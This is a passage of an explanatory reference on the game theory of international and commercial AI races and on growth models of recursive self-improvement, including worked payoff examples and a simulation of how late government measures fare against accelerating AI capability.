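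Their paper has no payoff table, but the argument fits a game with two moves. One state decides whether to bid for superintelligence, and its rival then decides whether to sabotage the bid. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the chance of war times the harm war would do. Suppose war would be ten times as bad as the bid succeeding, and sabotage lowers the bid's chance of success by 30 percentage points. The rival should then sabotage the bid only if it thinks the chance of sabotage causing a war is below 3 percent.

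The state considering a bid has to anticipate that decision. Let V be its gain from success, K its loss if sabotaged, and d the chance that its rival detects and stops the project. It holds back if d is greater than V/(V + K). When K equals V, any chance above 50 percent deters it. If it would lose only a tenth of V, in repairs and delay, d has to exceed about 91 percent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability requires each side to be able both to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it, which in this game means that d must be high for both states.

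Detection may be too difficult for this to work. The blogger thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence has a much less definite threshold than a nuclear bomb, and that developers could start hiding their work or spreading it over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies can get into most AI companies with a single unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They add that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a project keeps to the rules. This reply is less convincing for RSI, because a developer could automate its research in a data centre it already runs, where the work might look from outside much like ordinary use.

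Sabotage may also achieve too little. According to thezvi, developers keep backups, and he expects sabotage by insiders to become harder as AI takes over more of the work and the error-checking. He also finds it unclear what a few months' delay would gain. But during an intelligence explosion, a few months could be the leader's whole advantage. The saboteur might then take the lead itself, which would make sabotage a way of racing rather than preventing a race.

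The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. thezvi thinks missile strikes on data centres would probably lead to full-scale war. A rival that agrees may not believe the threat. He notes that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race because it slows both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

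Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep attacks low on the escalation ladder. States would develop better cyberattacks, make clear which actions they would answer and how, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build anyway, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. These measures would lower the risk of war, but several of them require rivals to agree on rules in advance, so MAIM depends partly on the kind of cooperation it is meant to replace.

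### Does racing serve a state's interest?

A government can favour racing without believing that superintelligence is safe. In both RAND's dilemma and the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that holds back alone is less likely to win and removes little or none of the danger. If the winner's lead compounds, attempts to catch up will mostly fail, as they did in Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion.

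Critics of a moratorium argue that each state has an incentive to keep developing AI even if both would gain from stopping together. Roussel and colleagues trace this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), among other sources. They also quote the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's superintelligence plans, backed by more than $53 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that even a two-sided moratorium would hold without verification or the threat of force, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium.

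Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the opposite view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). In Roussel and colleagues' summary, they see the race as a problem of trust rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that racing maximises the danger of great-power war and of losing control of AI, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. MAIM supports the point about war, since the more a state could gain from winning, the more its rivals have to fear and the more reason they have to attack first.

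Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Boris Babic and Brian Wong reached a similar conclusion in *Fortune* (2026), comparing the contest to a Stag Hunt. In their comparison, the stag partly represents avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as one state escalating because it overestimates the threat from the other.

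Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish pausing alone from pausing together. The case for racing is strong as an argument against pausing alone, while the case for restraint concerns pausing together. Both can be right in a Stag Hunt. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes can give states the assurance they need for joint restraint, even if they don't trust each other.

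How governments judge the danger remains in dispute. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that governments have since founded. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show whether any government would put C at 1, 5 or 50.

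Two governments may also judge the danger differently. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts C at 10 and the other puts it at 1, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The more worried government pauses whatever its rival does. The other races, wins 82 percent of the time, and creates a 12 percent chance of catastrophe for both. More evidence of danger would lead both to pause if it raised the less worried government's estimate of C above 1.6.

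## Games played over time: racing and slowing down

In a game played over time, a developer can slow down, watch whether its rival follows, and speed up again if the rival does not. A shared slowdown can then last without anyone to enforce it, as long as each side finds out soon enough what the other is doing.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government involvement. AI companies' calls for pacing raised this question that year. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress.

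A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot occur while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, the hazard rate of disaster is either constant or rises with the distance between the two. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

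Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at speed 1. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race while they are below the threshold, follow it at speed g once they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up while the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait, giving up its lead.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β, while the hazard and the discount rate r reduce the value of future profits. Racing from the threshold is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times a firm's current yearly profit. Pacing brings slower growth, g(α − β), but no hazard, so it is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times that profit. Pacing is better for both firms if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

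Suppose g = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3 a year. The cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year. At a hazard of 0.15, racing is worth 4 years of current profit and pacing 5. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.7, so the firms race despite a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about other people's losses.

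### Why both firms may race when both would rather pace

Both firms in the example would prefer joint pacing if the hazard is above 0.1, but racing can still be an equilibrium. A tied firm that slows down alone loses profit without reducing the danger, because its rival still advances the frontier.

A firm with a small lead has more influence, because it sets the frontier until its rival catches up. By slowing to speed g at the threshold, it avoids the hazard λ for a while. But it gives up capability at a rate of 1 − g, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. Each firm loses less profit growth in a joint slowdown, because its rival's slower progress also does less damage to its profits.

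This gives three ranges. Below 0.1, the firms race, and they cannot sustain joint pacing because either firm would gain by racing. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the game is a Stag Hunt. Above 0.25, joint pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not, because a leader would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

In the middle range, the threat to race forever after any breach can sustain a slowdown, but firms that can make such threats may not choose the safe option. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + λ is below α, as it is in the example at a hazard of 0.15, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the safety threshold and both earn higher payoffs than they would from pacing. A government should therefore not assume that an agreement between developers is safe just because both of them keep it.

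A pause also has to come early, because capabilities that already exceed the threshold stay dangerous while the firms wait. At a hazard of 0.15, tied firms prefer to wait only if safety work can catch up within about a year. If they start at the threshold and race, after about a year they are too far ahead for safety work to catch up in that time. A government that takes longer than a year or so to respond would then have to impose a pause that neither firm wanted.

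### When greater danger does not slow the race

A higher hazard favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and the first player wins a prize V. In a winner-takes-all race, the other player gets nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, both lose D.

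Because D appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is above I, however large D is. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200, a player prefers leading to following once V is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling D widens this region, because the lower threshold stays at 12.5 while the upper one rises to 112.5.

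Players who trust their own safety work have even more reason to rush. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With D = 200, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 20, twice the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan therefore predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

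This result depends on Tan's assumption that a race is already under way, so that if a player does not deploy first, its rival will. If both players can instead hold off, for a payoff of 0 each, the suicide region becomes a Stag Hunt. At V = 40 and D = 200, deploying first yields −18 and following yields −40, so a player would deploy only if it feared that its rival was about to. A larger D makes it less attractive to deploy against a rival that is waiting. Evidence of danger can then slow the race, but only if each player can tell that the other is holding back.

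### Making progress visible

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress. Each new model stays inside the firm for a fixed time before deployment, and it becomes visible and affects profits and risk only once deployed. A firm that races secretly can use this delay to build a lead before its rival responds.

Their formula gives the longest delay at which joint pacing can survive. With the numbers above, this limit is about 8 months at a hazard of 0.12, 22 months at 0.15 and four and a half years at 0.2. At 0.25 or higher, pacing can survive any delay. If the delay exceeds the limit, each firm gains by cheating, and the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

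A government could shorten the delay by requiring developers to report on their internal AI systems. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, in the companies. This matters more under RSI than in their model, where a hidden system is harmless and brings no advantage until it is deployed. With RSI, a hidden system could speed up the company's research and add to the danger before any release.

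Restraint also has to be visible. Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two firms that cannot start again once they stop. If monitoring is at or below a certain threshold, the model has an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and ruin is certain.

Information is less useful in a one-off race, because nobody can use it later to punish a cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness still helps in such a race unless it is highly decisive. In their main simulation, openness stops helping once giving up a tenth of full safety raises a state's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to about 65 percent.

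Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate the effects of secrecy and openness. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States learned the truth in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public and started a space race between two close rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

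Tan expects the effect of seeing a rival's progress to change during a race. While inspections show that the laggard is far from being able to deploy AGI, the leader can spend longer on safety. Once they show that the leader is nearly ready, the laggard may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. An intelligence explosion would shorten the first period, so a government relying on inspections would also need to make losing less damaging.

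### Faster safety work

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to different speeds of safety work, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 as before.

| Speed of safety work (g) | Firms race if the hazard is below | Always racing is not an equilibrium if the hazard is above | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Pacing |

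Faster safety work makes pacing more attractive because firms that follow the threshold give up less growth. A government could therefore slow the race by funding safety research, but this may not be enough to end it. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work is almost as fast as development.

Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises with distance, patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race, so they are more willing to pace.

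In other models, developers offset part of any safety gain by taking more risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed. But they speed up, and the chance falls only to 66 percent.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that a safety improvement can raise the total risk. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide when to deploy it. A more capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. In one worked case, if deploying the most capable version available has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys it before fully understanding the technology. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both always deploy it. A safety improvement that lowers the chance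 from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent therefore makes a disaster more likely. A large enough improvement still reduces the total risk.

### Changing what the winner gets

If the prize drives the race, a government can try to make winning matter less. In Gan's one-off model, labs under a common rule would accept another month of delay if it reduced the accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to offset their loss from waiting. A lab racing against two others would require a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, mainly because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize.

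In Gan's main case, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as sensitive to timing, the race would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. A lead might matter less if customers can switch to a later model, so rules that make switching easier could slow the race.

An ordinary profits tax might not discourage racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a flat tax takes the same share of profits from racing and pacing, so it leaves both cutoffs unchanged. A progressive tax could discourage racing by reducing how fast after-tax profits grow with capability. If it halved both α and β, it would halve the cutoffs to 0.05 and 0.125, and always racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15.

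Tan considers liability and sharing the prize. In the example with D = 200, an extra penalty of 400 for an unsafe AGI would lead a player to deploy only when this benefited the two players together. Giving the follower about 44 percent of the prize would have the same effect. Nobody could collect the penalty after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. He accepts that no developer could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some early deployments.

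### A deal with the laggard

A state that is behind may need a reason to stay out of the race. Stafford and colleagues find that a fairly capable laggard will cut corners on safety to win when enmity is high, so the risk of disaster can fall if the laggard catches up.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share some of its knowledge if the laggard stops its research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, two states do research that may produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but may also cause accidents that harm both. Under the deal, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either state breaks the deal, they race.

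Whether both sides accept the deal can depend on the size of the gap between them. In the main worked example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader three or more discoveries ahead prefers not to share, because it has little to fear. Both accept the deal only when the gap is two. If the harm from losing the race is a quarter as large, they don't reach a deal at any gap, because the leader is no longer worried enough to share.

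A leader can sometimes keep a laggard out of the race by sharing knowledge when paying it would fail. While the leader pays, its advantage grows until it no longer needs to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this will race at once. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race if the sharing stops. A leader's promise to share the benefits of superintelligence later has the same weakness as a promise of money, because nothing forces the leader to keep it after winning.

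The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent for the model. The United States and the Soviet Union at first agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. They added help with civilian nuclear power after other states, some of them able to build weapons within a decade, demanded something in return. Stafford and Trager count nine nuclear-armed states, although about 40 countries could have built the weapons. However, some studies found that states that received civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

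That problem could be worse with AI, since an older AI model can help a laggard do research. The deal can survive without inspections of the laggard if transformative AI is many discoveries away or accidents would be very harmful. Rapid recursive self-improvement would bring the breakthrough closer and make secret research more tempting, so the leader would need inspections more.

### A speed limit for firms that keep getting faster

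Fudenberg and Koh's model has no government, and improvements in AI never raise the firms' top speed. Its formulas still allow a rough calculation of what a speed limit would do. Suppose a government can reach both firms and, with enforcement strength E, lowers their top speed from 1 to 1 − E. Always racing then stops being an equilibrium if the hazard is above (1 − E − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.15, any E above 0.2 is enough. A lower top speed makes racing less worthwhile, so the government does not have to slow the firms all the way down to the speed of safety work.

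Suppose that AI assistance raises the firms' top speed by 40 percent, while safety work stays at 0.5. Without a government, the firms can pace jointly only if the hazard is at least 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, so at 0.15 they race. Always racing would stop being an equilibrium only if E were above 0.43. If safety work also became 40 percent faster, the hazard needed for pacing would be only 0.14, and the firms could still pace without a government. RSI could raise the top speed repeatedly, and enforcement would then have to keep getting stronger unless safety work kept up.

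## How fast self-improvement outruns a government

Fudenberg and Koh set their firms' top speed in advance. Growth models are meant to explain that speed by describing how much each gain in AI capability speeds up the next, and therefore how long a government has between a warning sign and danger.

### Feedback strength

Most of these models come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the speed at the start. The exponent e, the feedback strength, is how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^e. If e is 0, the growth rate never changes and capability grows exponentially. If e is 0.5, each doubling of capability takes 71 percent as long as the one before. If e is −0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

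If e is positive, capability passes every finite level in a finite time. With e = 1, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes six months, all the later ones together take another six, so capability passes every finite level within a year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, but the equation can still be useful if it describes part of the growth.

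Feedback strength can also change during self-improvement. In a simple 2020 model by the AI governance researcher Sammy Martin, AI did a rising share of the research, and growth moved from exponential (e = 0) to the pattern with e = 1.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces feedback strength to the loops that connect AI systems with AI research. It avoids "RSI" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to fully autonomous growth (METR, *Economics of recursive self improvement*, 2026). It asks instead whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs don't grow.

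The basic model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms directly affect how quickly researchers find better ones. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The model measures each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. The variable e is that sum minus 1.

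For example, suppose that 1 percent better algorithms directly raise the pace of discovery by 0.1 percent. They also raise AI capability by 1.2 percent, and each 1 percent of capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.5 percent. This second loop has a strength of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the total is 0.7 and e is −0.3. If AI becomes twice as useful in research and nothing else changes, the second loop rises to 1.2, the total to 1.3 and e to 0.3, and progress that was slowing down speeds up.

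Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort at AI companies have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about one doubling of effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. On these rough figures, acceleration sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which works out to about 15 percent more effort per point.

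The actual figure appears to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a model of Opus 4.8's generation made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. Even at 9 percent, 4.5 points would raise research effort by only about half. If existing algorithms have no direct effect on the pace of discovery, that corresponds to an e of about −0.4. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so the estimate does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

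*RSI Simulator*, from the investment firm Paradigm, is an interactive version of these models. The player runs an AI lab and invests labour, computing power and data until progress sustains itself. A separate explorer shows what happens when the elasticities change. Paradigm chose the game's settings for teaching, not forecasting.

### Why full automation need not cause an explosion

In the growth models, an intelligence explosion may not follow once a machine can design better machines, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find. I. J. Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

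*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation in which dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, then e = λ − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, e is −0.3, and each doubling of A takes 23 percent longer than the one before, even though the number of AI researchers doubles each time.

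Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort. A ratio above 1 means e is positive. Many papers write this ratio as r, while Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + e. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. On these figures, progress from fully automated research would slow down in chess and accelerate in language models.

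Chan and colleagues average three such estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so e is 0.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. At that point, progress that would take a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

The estimate of −0.4 is compatible with 0.39 because it describes research that people still lead, while 0.39 assumes full automation and no bottlenecks. Both estimates are uncertain. The data behind 0.39 come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have been made possible by more chips. The data also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true figure could be higher.

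The equation also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips, and the same amount of AI labour, over more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

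Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likely bottleneck. In a Monte Carlo simulation, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

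A government could therefore try to prevent an explosion by slowing efficiency gains. At the central estimate, lowering the returns on efficiency by about 6 percent would be enough. But estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so a regulator would not know whether a 6 percent cut was more than enough or far too little.

### Compute and other bottlenecks

AI systems that do research need computing power (compute) both to run and to carry out experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 percent. If research labour becomes plentiful while compute stays fixed, the speedup depends on how well labour can replace compute.

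Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an elasticity of substitution to measure how well research labour can replace experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. With an elasticity of 0.5 and two inputs that start out equally important, ten times as much labour raises research effort by 82 percent, and unlimited labour only doubles it. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate the real elasticity inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say software alone probably could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they do.

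Many past improvements to algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms add nothing until a company has more chips to use them on. In that case, a government could stop self-improvement by freezing the supply of chips. However, companies may have found such algorithms because their supply of chips was growing. Under a freeze, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, so the freeze might slow them less than expected from past data.

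Bottlenecks can also produce a growth spurt, in which acceleration sustains itself for a while and then stops. Suppose two processes each use half of the training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would at most double. In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. A spurt can still be dangerous if it produces dangerous capabilities before it stops.

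The number of AI researchers may be too large for the equations to hold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and do them at the same time.

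AI can also speed up its own progress by designing better chips, helping to produce more of them, and earning money that pays for further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such feedback loops in a simple simulation, in which fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip technology about 65 percent and chip production about 80 percent. The two chip loops are slower because they depend on factories that take years to build, so they would give a government more time.

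### How steep the curve can get

With any positive e, the basic equation leads to infinite capability by a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If no round can be shorter than a week, only a limited number can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however strong the feedback is.

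Infinite growth requires the time each round takes to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many fit into four years. Ord thinks real rounds are very unlikely to become that short, because steps such as training a model will always take some minimum time. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

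None of this makes recursive self-improvement slow enough to be safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Ord's analysis also implies that a government could not confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a short period, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves later. How fast progress appears to grow also depends on the scale used to measure it. Progress in computer chess, for example, looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

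### A worked simulation

The following simulation, made for this reference as an illustration, combines the growth equation with a government that responds late and only partly. Its inputs are round numbers that make the steps easy to repeat, not estimates.

1. **Growth.** Capability is 1 at the warning sign and grows as dA/dt = A^(1+e), with time in years. Danger begins at A = 10. Without a government, the time to danger is T = (1 − 10^(−e))/e, or the natural logarithm of 10 if e is 0.
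2. **Response.** After a response lag of L years, a measure with enforcement strength c removes that share of the speed. The T − L years of progress that remain now take (T − L)/(1 − c) years, so the measure adds (T − L)c/(1 − c) years. If L is longer than T, the measure comes too late.
3. **Outcome.** Safety work takes S years from the warning sign. The run fails if danger begins before the work is finished.
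4. **Repetition.** Draw c evenly between 0 and 1 many times and count the failures.

Take e = 0.5, L = 1 and S = 3. The time to danger is (1 − 0.316)/0.5 = 1.37 years, so 0.37 years remain when the measure takes effect. If the measure halves the speed, the remaining time doubles to 0.74 years, danger begins after 1.74 years, and the run fails. If it cuts the speed by 90 percent, the remaining time grows to 3.7 years, danger begins after 4.7 years, and the run succeeds.

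A formula gives the weakest measure that works, so the random draws are unnecessary. If T lies between L and S, c has to be at least (S − T)/(S − L), which in the example is 1.63/2, or about 82 percent. Since c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, about 82 percent of runs fall short. The table gives the results for four values of e, again with L = 1 and S = 3.

| Feedback strength e | Time to danger T (years) | Capability when the measure takes effect | Runs that fail |
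|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.32 | 2.3 | 0% |
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.7 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 4.0 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.90 | Already above 10 | 100% |

At e = −0.5, the safety work finishes in time even if the government does nothing. At e = 1, danger begins about five weeks before the measure takes effect, so even a full halt comes too late. Between these values, halving the speed after a year delays danger by nearly 16 months at e = 0 but only 4.4 months at e = 0.5, because much less of the rise in capability remains by then.

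No simulation runs fail at the lower of the two published estimates, −0.4, but 74 percent fail at the higher one, 0.39. Chan and colleagues also assume a faster start than the simulation does. With their first doubling of 4.5 months, capability would rise tenfold in about 11 months, and a government that needed a year to respond would be too late.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

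| Change | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 35% | 82% | 100% |
| **Response lag of 0.25 years** | 0% | 25% | 59% | 76% |
| **Safety work of 1.5 years** | 0% | 0% | 26% | 100% |
| **Half the starting speed** | 0% | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| **Danger begins at A = 100** | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| **Enforcement strength from 0.5 to 1** | 0% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| **Growth rate at most doubles** | 0% | 35% | 77% | 85% |

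A shorter response lag helps most when feedback is strong, but it isn't enough on its own. Even a government that acted on the day of the warning would have to remove 54 percent of the speed at e = 0.5 and 70 percent at e = 1. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. In the simulation, preparation makes success possible at e = 1, but only if the prepared measure is also strong.

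Faster safety work has no such limit, because if the work finishes before T, no government action is needed. But cutting a month from the lag can reduce failures more than cutting a month from the safety work. At e = 0.5, taking nine months off the lag lowers the failure rate from 82 to 59 percent, while taking nine months off the safety work lowers it only to 71 percent. Halving the safety work to 1.5 years lowers it to 26 percent. At e = 1, the same halving doesn't reduce failures by itself, because danger still begins before the government acts and before the work is finished. With a lag of 0.25 years and safety work of 1.5 years, 48 percent of runs fail.

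Halving the starting speed has a large effect because it doubles the time to danger. A government would gain this extra time by slowing AI development before any warning sign. A constant speed-up of the kind Ord describes has the opposite effect. If growth is ten times as fast from the start, danger begins after 12 weeks even at e = 0, and every run with a one-year lag fails.

The capability level at which an AI becomes dangerous is hard to know in advance, but it makes little difference to the timing when feedback is strong. Raising that level from 10 to 100 delays the danger by 2.3 years at e = 0, about five months at e = 0.5 and about a month at e = 1.

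The failure percentages depend on the range of c as much as on the growth equation. At e = 0.5, 82 percent of runs fail if every enforcement strength is equally likely. That falls to 63 percent if the government always removes at least half the speed, and rises to 100 percent if it never removes more than half. The required enforcement strength is 82 percent in all three cases, so it is more informative than the failure percentages.

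The last row tests Ord's point about generation times by capping the growth rate at twice its starting value, so capability can never become infinite. Whether capability can become infinite matters less to a government than how soon it passes the danger level. At e = 1, the cap raises the time to danger from 0.90 to 1.30 years, which gives a government with a one-year lag a small chance. At e = 0.5, the time rises only from 1.37 to 1.46 years.

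### An unregulated rival

The analysis so far assumes that the government has authority over every developer. If a rival in another country follows the same curve with a follower lag of half a year, it reaches danger at T + 0.5 years, whatever the government does at home. A full domestic halt then delays danger by only half a year, and at e = 1 it causes no delay unless it takes effect before the leader reaches danger.

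If safety work takes three years, a domestic measure fails when the rival is only half a year behind. At e = 0, the rival reaches danger after 2.8 years, so the failure rate rises from 35 to 100 percent. At e = 0.5, it does so after 1.87 years, and the failure rate rises from 82 to 100 percent. A domestic measure can succeed only if the rival is at least S − T behind, which is about 8 months at e = 0, 20 months at e = 0.5 and 25 months at e = 1.

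A rival this close in time can look far behind in capability. When an unregulated leader reaches a capability of 10, a rival half a year behind is at 6.1 if e is 0, 3.1 if e is 0.5, and 1.7 if e is 1. A government that judged the rival by its current systems would overestimate how much time it had, especially when feedback was strongest.

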